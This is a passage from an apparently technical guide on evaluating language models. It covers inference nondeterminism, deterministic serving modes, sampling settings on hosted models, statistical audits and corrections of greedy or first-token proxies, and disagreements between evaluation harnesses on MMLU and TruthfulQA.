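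The text changed far more often than the score. On MATH500, over 90% of the distilled Qwen model's responses in BF16 diverged at some point between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning models' two leading tokens are often very close in probability, which gives rounding errors more chances to change which token is chosen. The token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones.

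Numerical noise affects sampled evaluations less, because averaging reduces it along with the randomness of the draws. At a temperature of 0.7 in BF16, the distilled Qwen model's average AIME score over 16 runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations. Independent draws alone could produce that much variation, since 16 runs on 30 problems make 480 responses, and their average could have a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. Yuan and colleagues, however, attribute the variation largely to limited precision. With 64 runs, the observed standard deviation fell to 0.4 points.

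They advise sampling several times and reporting error bars if there is enough compute, and otherwise running greedy decoding in FP32, which doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They also propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but does the arithmetic in FP32. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged.

These figures probably overstate the problem for short factual answers, which have fewer positions where a flip can occur. But when a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before naming a capital city, its text is as prone to change between runs as when it solves an equation, although many of those changes will not affect the answer.

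### One prompt sent a thousand times

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both are correct. An evaluator who graded only the birth date or the city would have given every completion the same grade.

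The 992-to-8 split reflects how often server conditions led to each continuation, and doesn't estimate the model's probabilities. Rounding could reverse the order of the two continuations only if they were almost tied, so sampling at temperature 1 would choose them about equally often at that point.

Thinking Machines Lab traces the variation to batch size. A server groups each request with others that arrive at about the same time, so the batch size changes with traffic, and the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. A user's text can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no information passes between requests. The company also disputes a common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues give, that parallel GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time, and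 generating text with a language model normally involves no step whose result depends on which thread finishes first.

This account also fits the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, since they deliberately varied the batch size and hardware. The dispute matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because fixing the batch size wouldn't help if thread timing were the cause.

The remedy is to split each sum the same way for every batch size, which is called batch invariance. Software that aims for a certain number of parts may split 1,000 terms into four parts of 250 in one batch and into a different number in another. Batch-invariant software instead uses a fixed part size, such as 256, which splits the same terms into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With this change, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical.

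Deterministic generation was also slower. In a test of 1,000 short responses from the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU, the standard software took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with improved code for one of the operations took 42. Thinking Machines Lab hadn't put much effort into optimizing the deterministic software.

### Deterministic modes in serving software

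Evaluators who run open-weight models themselves can now use one vLLM setting to make the output independent of the batch size and the order of requests. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes this mode, which is still in beta. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs of compute capability 8.0 or higher and on some AMD and Intel hardware. The developers have verified it on models including DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen3 models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. When a model is spread over several GPUs, the mode doesn't yet support some unusual model dimensions, though none of the verified models has them.

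LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar mode for SGLang, another widely used program for serving models, in the same month as the Thinking Machines post. The mode is off by default and, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, works with three implementations of attention, the operation that combines information across tokens. SGLang includes a test that sends the same prompt at varying batch sizes and counts the distinct outputs. The count should be one, which is worth checking on the actual model and hardware before relying on the mode. For runs without the mode, SGLang's developers suggest turning off one of its caches and sending one request at a time, which makes outputs "mostly deterministic".

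Batch invariance doesn't guarantee the same output on a different type of GPU, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out. FP32 is more useful to an evaluator who wants colleagues with other hardware to get the same text, because it made most responses identical across the two GPU types that Yuan and colleagues tested. Batch invariance is enough for exact repetition on one machine and may take less compute than FP32.

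### Repeatable answers and representative answers

In a deterministic mode, the same request produces the same answer again, but that answer may not be representative of what users receive. On the invented "Popular errors" benchmark, a deterministic mode would return the greedy score of 50% on every run, although sampled responses average 65%. It would also reproduce Qwen2-7B's lucky answer to the karate problem every time.

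Sampled answers can be repeatable too. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the random draws start from a seed, a number that fixes their sequence, and the default seed is 42. Repeating a request at a temperature of 0.8 therefore returns the same response each time unless the user changes the seed.

An evaluator who used the same seed for every request could send a question 100 times and receive the same random draw 100 times. For the French question with the earlier toy probabilities, there is a 4.2% chance that this draw is "Lyon", in which case the evaluation would report that the model always answers Lyon. Giving each request its own seed makes the samples varied and keeps the whole set repeatable.

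Repeated greedy runs are also a poor guide to how much sampled answers vary. With a margin of 0.5 between two letters, the runner-up gets 38% of sampled responses at *T* = 1, but rounding errors will seldom be large enough to put it first. A hundred greedy runs might agree completely while more than a third of users see the other answer. (For safety measurements, the same false steadiness can conceal a rare harmful answer.)

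A greedy answer that changes between runs supports a safer inference than one that stays the same. The change means the model's top two tokens were nearly tied at some point before the answer, so its sampled answers probably differ too. Questions whose greedy answers change are good candidates for repeated sampling.

### What hosted models allow

With a hosted model, the evaluator can't choose the hardware, the number format or the batch size. As of November 2026, many hosted models don't let the evaluator choose the temperature either:

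| Hosted model | Temperature setting |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | developers must leave it out |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | can cause an error |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | any value other than the default causes an error |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | apparently still adjustable |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning effort "none" | adjustable, according to users |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | adjustable |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k (a rule that keeps only the *k* most probable tokens). Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that the same three parameters can make requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 fail. Anthropic allows only their default values on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts requests that change the temperature, since the release notes mention that its text may lack a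 watermark if a request does this.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons before responding, is "none" by default. Users in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, report that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p at that setting, while reasoning models generally accept neither. An evaluator who requires temperature zero may therefore test the model without reasoning, even if the product uses it with reasoning.

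The sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Flash to zero. But Google advises leaving Gemini 3 at 1.0, so a model may accept a temperature of zero but not work well at that setting.

Log-probabilities are also hard to get. Anthropic's list of request parameters for its Ruby library has no `logprobs` option. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that models in the GPT-5 series reject requests for log-probabilities with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 did return some. Even with GPT-5.1, a request that specified only how many top tokens to list succeeded but returned no log-probabilities. These are users' tests of older models, and the rules change with each release, so evaluators should send a test request to the exact model they plan to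 use and check that it returns log-probabilities.

When a model's API returns an error, the evaluator at least learns that a setting isn't available. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that its service, which passes requests to many companies' models, ignores the temperature for Claude Sonnet 5. A harness that requests temperature zero through OpenRouter would then run normally and record the evaluation as greedy, but the responses would come from the model's default sampling.

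### Choosing a readout and recording the run

If a hosted model returns log-probabilities for the tokens it generates, the evaluator can use first-token scoring, subject to the checks on letter probabilities described earlier. For whole-answer scoring, the service must also score text that the evaluator supplies. If the model accepts a temperature setting but returns no log-probabilities, the evaluator can still compare greedy text with text sampled at the product's settings.

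If neither is available, the evaluator can only sample text at the default settings. The proxies can't be used then, but they are also much less needed, because other developers using the model through the same service get the default sampling too. The evaluator still has to match the product's prompt, tools and reasoning effort.

One sampled response per question can be enough if only the average score matters. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, this estimates the expected sampled score with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Estimating how often the model gives a particular answer to one question takes far more responses per question. Even with 100 responses, the standard error of that frequency can be as high as five percentage points.

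Older harnesses can fail on such models. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, can always reason before it answers, and its reasoning counts towards the token limit, so a response can hit the limit before any answer appears. A limit of 16 tokens, like the one in the traditional Chinese medicine benchmark, could produce many empty responses that a harness would mark wrong. Fable 5.2 also rejects requests that supply the start of its response, so an evaluator can't use an opening such as "The answer is" to make the answer letter come first.

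For any run, the evaluator should record the exact model version, the date, the full prompt, the token limit and every sampling setting, noting which were left at their defaults. The evaluator should also record reasoning effort, because its default can differ between models, as it does between Claude Opus 5.5 (medium) and Fable 5.2 (high). For a model on the evaluator's own hardware, the record should also include the serving software and its version, the number format, the GPU type and count, the batch size, the seeds and whether a deterministic mode was on.

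For a hosted model, the record should name the service that handled the requests and the model that wrote each response. Fable 5.2 has an optional feature that forwards a request to another model, such as Claude Opus 5, when its safety classifiers decline it. With that feature on, a benchmark score can combine answers from two models, and the questions forwarded to the second are likely to be the sensitive ones.

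Evaluators can't repeat a run once the developer withdraws the model, even if they have a complete record of it. Raimondi and colleagues, for example, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature zero, and Anthropic plans to retire that model from the Claude API on November 30, 2026, according to its release notes. Evaluators who save every raw response can still apply a new extraction rule or a different judge to the old answers after that date.

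## Testing a proxy against sampled answers

The gap between a proxy and the sampled answers varies with the model, the prompt and the questions, so a gap measured on another model is only a rough guide. An evaluator can audit the proxy on the model at hand by sampling answers to a random subset of the questions and comparing them with the proxy's answers on the same questions. This takes far fewer responses than sampling the whole benchmark many times, and the evaluator can also use the results to correct the proxy's score.

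### Collecting the sampled answers

The evaluator first sets the prompt and sampling settings to those the product uses, because these determine the answer distribution the proxy has to predict. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends testing under conditions close to actual use. It also recommends that evaluators document and justify their choice of temperature, top-p and top-k. The proxy can use a different prompt, such as one with lettered options. The audit then measures the full difference between the proxy and what users see, including the effect of the different prompt.

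The next step is to draw the audited questions at random rather than take the first 500 in the file, since many benchmarks group their questions by subject. Even with a random draw, the standard error has to account for questions that share a source, because a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. Accounting for the shared passages gave a standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent.

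*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) uses a formula from survey statistics to calculate this loss. If each source supplies *m* questions, and the scores of two questions from the same source have correlation *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so 500 questions carry as much information as 227 independent ones. Drawing one question from each source avoids the loss if there are enough sources of similar size.

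The model then answers each audited question *k* times in separate requests, with a different seed each time if the software uses one. Refusals and responses that hit the token limit stay in the data as separate categories, since users receive those too. Running a few questions first will reveal a faulty extraction rule before it affects thousands of responses.

Finally, the evaluator groups the answers that mean the same thing. For arithmetic, comparing the final numbers is enough. For open questions, *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) suggests grouping two responses if each implies the other, as judged by a second model. The evaluator has to apply the same rule to the proxy's answer. A rule that separates "USA" from "United States" makes agreement look too low, and one that merges "Guinea" with "Guinea-Bissau" makes it look too high. Reading a few dozen pairs by hand will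 show which kind of error is more common.

The grouped answers can also reveal mistakes in the answer key. Zhang and colleagues drew 50 responses per problem from Llama-3.1-70B on GSM8K and picked out 18 problems where the model was fairly consistent but right at most 10% of the time. Eight of the 18 had a wrong key or an ambiguous question. In one, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days, and the key gives the total as 150 instead of 240. A faulty key distorts accuracy but not the agreement rate, which is one reason to report both.

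### The ceiling on agreement

The audit's agreement rate is the share of samples that match the proxy's answer, averaged over the questions. Even a perfect proxy won't reach 100%. It gives one fixed answer per question, and a fixed answer can't match a random sample more often than the most common answer occurs. If *s*ᵢ(*a*) is the share of responses to question *i* that give answer *a*, and *a*ᵢ is the proxy's answer, then

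$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i(a_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_a s_i(a)$$

On the invented "Mostly known" benchmark, the correct answer's share of samples is 0.9 on 60% of the questions, 0.6 on 20% and 0.3 on 20%. Greedy text always gives the most common answer on this benchmark and matches a single sample 76% of the time, which is the highest rate any fixed answer could reach. The other 24% is due to variation between the model's samples.

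A proxy should be judged by how far its agreement with the samples falls below the ceiling. Suppose another proxy agrees with 70% of samples on the same benchmark, which is 6 points below the ceiling. This shortfall might come from 30% of the questions, if the proxy's answer is 0.2 less probable than the most common answer on each (0.4 against 0.6, for example), or from 7.5% of the questions, if it is 0.8 less probable (0.1 against 0.9). On those questions, users see the proxy's answers fairly often in the first case but seldom in the second, where the evaluator should read the questions.

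Using the leading answer's share of the samples as the ceiling tends to overstate it, which makes a good proxy look worse than it is. If a model gives two answers equally often, the leading one will average 62% of ten samples rather than 50%, because chance usually puts one ahead. An evaluator can instead pick the leading answer from half the samples and measure its share in the other half. This estimate tends to be slightly low, because a less likely answer sometimes leads in the first half, so on average the true ceiling lies between the two estimates.

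### The accuracy gap

The evaluator estimates the accuracy gap by subtracting the proxy's score from the sampled score on each question and averaging the differences. Miller recommends this paired calculation for comparing two models, and it works equally well for two readouts of one model. Questions that are hard for one readout are usually hard for the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels. On 500 questions like those in "Mostly known", with ten samples each, the paired standard error of the gap is 1.1 points. It would be 2.2 points if the evaluator combined the two scores' standard errors as though the scores came from different questions.

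Zhang and colleagues measured the gap with 50 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 and no truncation. The models, all now old, reasoned in text before answering. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and MuSR tests multi-step reasoning about short narratives.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, greedy / sampled | IFEval, greedy / sampled | MuSR, greedy / sampled |
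|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2 / 46.1 | 74.5 / 71.1 | 24.8 / 29.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.8 / 63.4 | 82.6 / 80.2 | 56.3 / 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 / 53.0 | 72.6 / 71.2 | 49.2 / 50.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 39.7 / 36.3 | 51.4 / 49.8 | 49.7 / 50.8 |

Greedy text scored higher than sampled text for every model on IFEval and lower for every model on MuSR. A correction estimated on one benchmark could therefore increase the error on another. It may not carry over between models either, since the gap on MMLU-Pro was at most 0.4 points for three of the models and 3.4 for Ministral.

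### Margins against sampled frequencies

A margin predicts more than which answer leads. Under the conditions described earlier, it also gives the share of samples that choose each option, and an audit can test this. The evaluator calculates the predicted share for each question at the product's temperature, sorts the questions into bands by margin, and compares the average prediction in each band with the share of samples that actually chose the leading option. For an invented audit of 500 two-option questions at *T* = 1, with ten samples each, the result might look like this:

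| Margin | Questions | Predicted share of leading option | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 60 | 62% | 60% |
| 1 to 2 | 80 | 82% | 79% |
| 2 to 4 | 140 | 95% | 92% |
| over 4 | 220 | 99.5% | 90% |

The two-point difference in the lowest band could easily be noise, since 60 questions with ten samples each give a standard error of at least 2 points. In the top band, the standard error can't exceed about 2 points, so the 9.5-point difference is a real failure of the proxy. A likely cause is that the model refuses some of these questions, or opens with a word such as "Sure" and then chooses the other option. An evaluator who looked only at the overall agreement rate might miss that the errors are in the band where the proxy implies the highest confidence.

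This test doesn't use the answer key, unlike the calibration that Huang and colleagues studied. A model that gives a false answer 99.5% of the time would therefore pass if the margin predicted that share.

### The precision of a sampled score

Sampled scores have two sources of error. A different set of questions might have been harder or easier, and a different set of draws might have gone better or worse. Miller separates them with the law of total variance. If question *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of a correct sampled answer, and an evaluator draws *k* answers to each of *n* independent questions, then

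$$\text{Var}(\hat A) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{k}\right]$$

Var(*p*) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is the variance of a single answer to a question, averaged over questions. Zhang and colleagues derive the same formula by treating the benchmark's questions as a random sample. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

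On "Mostly known", the average of *p* is 0.72 and the average of *p*² is 0.576. Var(*p*) is therefore 0.576 − 0.72² = 0.0576, and E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is 0.72 − 0.576 = 0.144. With 400 questions of this kind, the standard error falls as follows:

| Samples per question, *k* | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points |
| no limit | 1.2 points |

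Going from one sample to ten removes most of the error that repeated sampling can remove. The remaining 1.2 points come from the choice of questions. Miller's rule is to raise *k* until E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/*k* is small compared with Var(*p*).

The 4,000 responses come from only 400 questions, and ten answers to one question provide little information about the other questions an evaluator might have asked. Treating the responses as independent is a common mistake that would give a standard error of 0.7 points, about half the true value.

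Greedy decoding removes the noise from random draws, but each answer then scores 1 or 0, which exaggerates the differences between questions. On "Mostly known", the standard error over 400 questions is 2.0 points, slightly smaller than with one sample per question and larger than with two. The score is also centred on 80% instead of 72%. Miller gives a more extreme example, a true/false test on which *p* is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Moving from *T* = 1 to *T* = 0 leaves the expected score unchanged but triples the variance due to the questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more sampling can't reduce that variance. He therefore advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, unless the lower temperature is the one under study.

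He prefers to average the probability of the correct answer instead of counting how often it ranks first. If the model answers in its first token and the checks on margins hold, this average is as precise as the "no limit" estimate and requires no sampling. On "Mostly known", the estimate would be 72%, with a standard error of 1.2 points.

The formula can also help detect a faulty run. Zhang and colleagues report that the best and worst of Llama-3.1-8B's single runs on GSM8K differed by 18.6 points. Based on their standard errors, the best and worst of fifty runs should differ by about 3 points if answers to the 1,319 problems are drawn independently. Qwen2.5-7B's runs differed by 2.3 points, which is consistent with that estimate. The larger gap therefore probably reflects a fault in at least one run and shouldn't count as evidence of how noisy sampling is.

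### More questions or more samples

If the only limit is the total number of responses, using more questions always gives a smaller standard error than drawing more samples per question, because each repeated sample takes the place of a new question, which would have reduced both terms of the variance. With 4,000 responses, the standard error is 1.3 points for 400 questions with ten samples each, and 0.7 points for 4,000 questions with one sample each.

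Questions may have costs of their own, however. Someone may have to write and check each one, or look up what counts as a correct answer. If a new question costs as much as *c* responses, the best number of samples per question is

$$k^{*} = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\text{Var}(p)}}$$

For "Mostly known", the best number of samples is about 1.6 times the square root of *c*, so ten samples are best when a question costs as much as 40 responses. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to coding problems, where the tested models were much more consistent from run to run. Repeating a coding problem becomes worthwhile once it costs more than about 3.5 responses, and five runs are best when it costs about 88. The exact number of runs matters little. Compared with the best number, using five runs widens the confidence interval by 1.3% if problems cost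 ten times more than that, and by 9% if they cost ten times less.

The response budget can be spread unevenly. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed number of responses between new tasks and repeats of earlier ones. With 1,100 responses per model configuration on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the method gave narrower intervals on average than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

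Once every available question is in use, repeated sampling helps more when comparing two models than when scoring one. The same questions are hard for similar models, so differences in difficulty partly cancel when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other, but the noise from both models' draws remains. Wang (2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*) measured both kinds of noise across many benchmarks and pairs of models and found that the noise from the draws is typically larger.

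One sampled response per question is enough to estimate the accuracy gap and the agreement rate. An audit usually also needs several responses per question to identify the most common answer, which sets the ceiling to compare the agreement rate with. A reasonable compromise is to sample one response to each of many questions for the gap, and ten or more to each question in a smaller random subset for the ceiling.

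### When the benchmark is the whole population

All these standard errors treat the benchmark as a sample of the questions an evaluator cares about. Sometimes the benchmark is all of them. Wang's example is a driving test whose questions are public, where a learner needs to know only those. In that case, nobody could have drawn a harder set, and Var(*p*) drops out if the model answers every question:

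$$\text{Var}(\hat A) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{nk}$$

For 400 questions like those in "Mostly known", the standard error is now 1.9 points with one sample each and 0.6 with ten, and it approaches zero as the number of samples grows. The evaluator can't add questions, so only repeated sampling can improve precision. If the evaluator samples only *n* of the benchmark's *N* questions, Var(*p*) stays in the formula but is multiplied by about 1 − *n*/*N*. This barely changes the standard error for an audit of 400 questions out of 10,000. For an audit of 400 out of 500, with ten samples each, it lowers the standard error from 1.3 points to 0.8.

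*New Report*, a 2026 summary of work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two targets "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the usual standard error gave intervals for benchmark accuracy that were much too wide. Two models could also differ significantly on the benchmark itself without good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

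What an audit should estimate depends on which questions the claim covers. "Greedy text gives nearly the same score as sampling on this benchmark" covers a fixed set. "This model answers factual questions correctly 72% of the time" covers a much larger one, so its standard error has to include Var(*p*). On MuSR, with 50 samples for each of 756 questions, the random draws contribute only about 0.2 points of standard error to Llama-3.1-8B's sampled score. The 4.2-point gap between greedy and sampled text is therefore beyond doubt on those questions, but its size on new questions of the same kind is less certain.

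With a fixed set, it also helps to spend more samples on the questions whose answers vary most. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that evaluations need a theory of capability, sets out a two-step version. The evaluator samples every question a few times, estimates the standard deviation of its scores, and divides the remaining samples in proportion to those estimates. On "Mostly known", this lowers the standard error by less than 3%, because the answers to every question there vary somewhat. If the model were completely consistent on 80% of the questions and split evenly on the rest, concentrating the samples on the other 20% would cut the variance to a fifth. However, a question with *p* = 0.9 gives five correct answers in a row 59% of the time. It would then look consistent and get no further samples, so each question needs a minimum number in the second round as well.

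### Correcting the proxy's score

A biased proxy can still be useful if the audit measures the bias. The evaluator runs the proxy on all *N* questions, samples answers to a random subset of *n*, and adds the average difference to the proxy's score:

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{audit}} (\hat p_i - g_i)$$

Here *g*ᵢ is the proxy's score on question *i*, and *p̂*ᵢ is the share of the *k* samples that are correct. Suppose greedy text scores 80% on 10,000 questions, and in an audit of 500 of them at *k* = 10, the sampled score averages 8 points below the greedy score. The corrected estimate is then 72%.

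The method is a case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed to combine a machine-learning system's many predictions with a few reliable measurements (*Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023). For averages, it is the same as the difference estimator of survey sampling. It needs no assumption about how accurate the predictions are. The correction removes the bias on average, as long as the audit is a random sample and nobody tuned the proxy on the audited questions.

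It doesn't necessarily make the estimate much more precise. If the 10,000 questions resemble "Mostly known", the corrected score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the audit on its own, ignoring the proxy, has 1.2. The saving is equivalent to about 60 extra audited questions. Greedy text is a weak proxy here because its errors vary so much between questions. It is too high by 0.1 on 60% of them, too high by 0.4 on 20%, and too low by 0.3 on the rest. (If the audited questions weren't among the 10,000, the saving would disappear, because the two sets would differ by chance.)

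The plain correction gives greedy text more credit than it deserves. *PPI++* (2023) improves it by multiplying the proxy's scores by a weight *λ* in both sums:

$$\hat A_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{audit}} (\hat p_i - \lambda g_i)$$

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction and a weight of 0 gives the audit alone. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes that the best weight is closely related to the correlation between the proxy and the target. In this example, sampled answers are correct 82.5% of the time on questions that greedy decoding answers correctly, and 30% of the time on the rest. The best weight is the difference, 0.525, because each additional correct greedy answer predicts only 0.525 more correct sampled answers.

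Suppose the random audit is slightly easy, so that greedy text scores 82% on it and the sampled answers score 73%. The plain correction subtracts the full 2 points by which the audit was too easy for greedy text, giving 71%. The weighted correction subtracts only 0.525 of that, about 1 point, and gives 72%, the correct figure. Weighting reduces the standard error to about 0.8 points, the same as auditing nearly 1,200 questions without a proxy. It can therefore save a good deal of auditing even when the proxy is weak, whereas the plain correction would save little.

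*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, however biased the proxy is. An evaluator can therefore keep the estimate unbiased by taking the weight from earlier data. Estimating the weight from the audit itself is simpler and makes little difference with hundreds of questions, but can mislead with a few dozen.

A better proxy makes the corrected score more precise. If first-token scoring passes the calibration test and the evaluator averages the correct option's predicted share, noise from the ten draws is the only large error left in the audit's differences, and the corrected score has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

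Before adopting any of these methods, the evaluator should compare them with sampling more questions. The audit used 5,000 responses. Sampling one response to each of 5,000 questions, with no proxy, gives a standard error of 0.6 points, which is lower than the weighted greedy correction achieved with the same number of responses. The correction is therefore most useful when the number of questions is limited, for instance because an expert has to work out which answers to each one are acceptable. If generating text is the main constraint, it is usually better to sample one response to each of many questions and use the proxy as a small supplement.

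### Accepting, correcting or dropping a proxy

The evaluator should decide how large an accuracy gap is tolerable before running the audit, and accept the proxy's score only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap falls within that tolerance. An insignificant gap isn't enough. With 50 questions and one sample each, the gap on "Mostly known" has a standard error of about 6 points, so an audit that small would usually fail to detect the 8-point bias. Miller's sample-size formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, comes to

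$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times \text{Var}(\hat p - g)}{\delta^2}$$

An audit needs about 560 questions at *k* = 10, or 1,690 at *k* = 1, to detect a gap of 3 points with questions as variable as these. The *k* = 1 audit uses less than a third as many responses.

If the proxy replaces individual answers, its agreement rate must also be close to the ceiling, and someone should read the questions where it falls furthest below. If the proxy predicts how often users see each answer, its predictions must match the sampled frequencies in every band of the calibration table, including the most confident one. Both checks should cover sensitive questions separately when there are enough of them, because a model that refuses 5% of all questions may refuse half of the sensitive ones.

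Correction is the right choice when the bias is too large to accept, only the average score matters, and the weighted estimate is clearly more precise than the audit alone. Each model in a comparison needs its own audit, because one model's correction may not suit another.

The evaluator should drop the proxy when it adds no precision, or when the goal is to predict individual answers and its agreement rate is well below the ceiling. Correcting the average doesn't improve predictions of individual answers or help estimate how often a rare answer occurs. If the problem is fixable, such as an extraction rule that misses correct responses, it makes sense to repair the proxy and test it again on questions not used in the repair. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes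 in this kind of work. Any change to the model version, the product's prompt or its sampling settings requires a new audit, though a small one may be enough to show whether the old gap still holds.

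## Checking whether two harnesses agree

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the scores differed because the leaderboard and LLaMA's developers had run the benchmark with different harnesses.

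### Three versions of MMLU

The leaderboard ran the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which Biderman and colleagues maintain. LLaMA's developers had adapted the original MMLU code from Berkeley. Hugging Face compared both with a third implementation, from Stanford's HELM suite. All three put five solved examples before each question and labelled the four options with letters, but each used a different readout.

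The Berkeley code used first-token scoring. HELM took the model's most probable next token from the whole vocabulary and marked it correct only if it was the right letter. If the most probable token was "Zygote" and the right letter came second, the Berkeley code marked the answer correct and HELM marked it wrong. The January 2023 version of the Language Model Evaluation Harness used whole-answer scoring on the complete options, including the letter, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

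| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | Language Model Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Whole-answer scoring lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points but raised Falcon-7B's by 7 to 10. The three weakest models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose a letter, and about a third when the harness scored the text of the options. They could probably distinguish plausible answers from implausible ones to some extent, but couldn't reliably match an answer to its letter.

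The prompts differed as well as the readout. The Berkeley and HELM prompts opened with a line naming the subject, which the Language Model Evaluation Harness left out. The Berkeley prompt had no "Question:" label, and only the Language Model Evaluation Harness put "Choices:" before the options.

The table shows that such details, and not only the choice between these two readouts, affected the results. HELM scored higher than the Berkeley code for five of the eight models, by up to 2.4 points. If the prompts and the accepted spellings of each letter had been identical, HELM could never have scored higher, because a letter that is the most probable token overall is also the most probable of the four letters.

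A contributor then changed the Language Model Evaluation Harness to match the Berkeley code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. So even two MMLU scores from the same harness may not be comparable if one predates the change.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes LLaMA-65B's score of 63.7% to HELM, while *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) attributes it to the Berkeley code. Hugging Face's table lists 63.7% as the HELM score, but the text of the same article also gives 63.7% for the Berkeley code.

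### One model in three packages

The same problem affects newer software. In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA using three evaluation packages. They requested the same settings each time, including greedy decoding, no solved examples, 300 questions and a random seed of 42.

| Package | What it scored, according to Li and colleagues | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language Model Evaluation Harness 0.4.5 | the log-probability of each answer's text | 46.0% |
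| HELM 0.5.5 | the likelihood of targets that join the pieces of the question into one text | 61.7% |
| Inspect 0.3.21 | the log-probability of the option letters | 67.7% |

The request for greedy decoding had no effect, because all three packages scored candidate answers instead of generating text. On BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, the same model scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect.

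"Zero-shot" (no solved examples) can also mean different things in different harnesses. According to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, the Language Model Evaluation Harness puts six question-and-answer pairs before every TruthfulQA question, even in its zero-shot setting.

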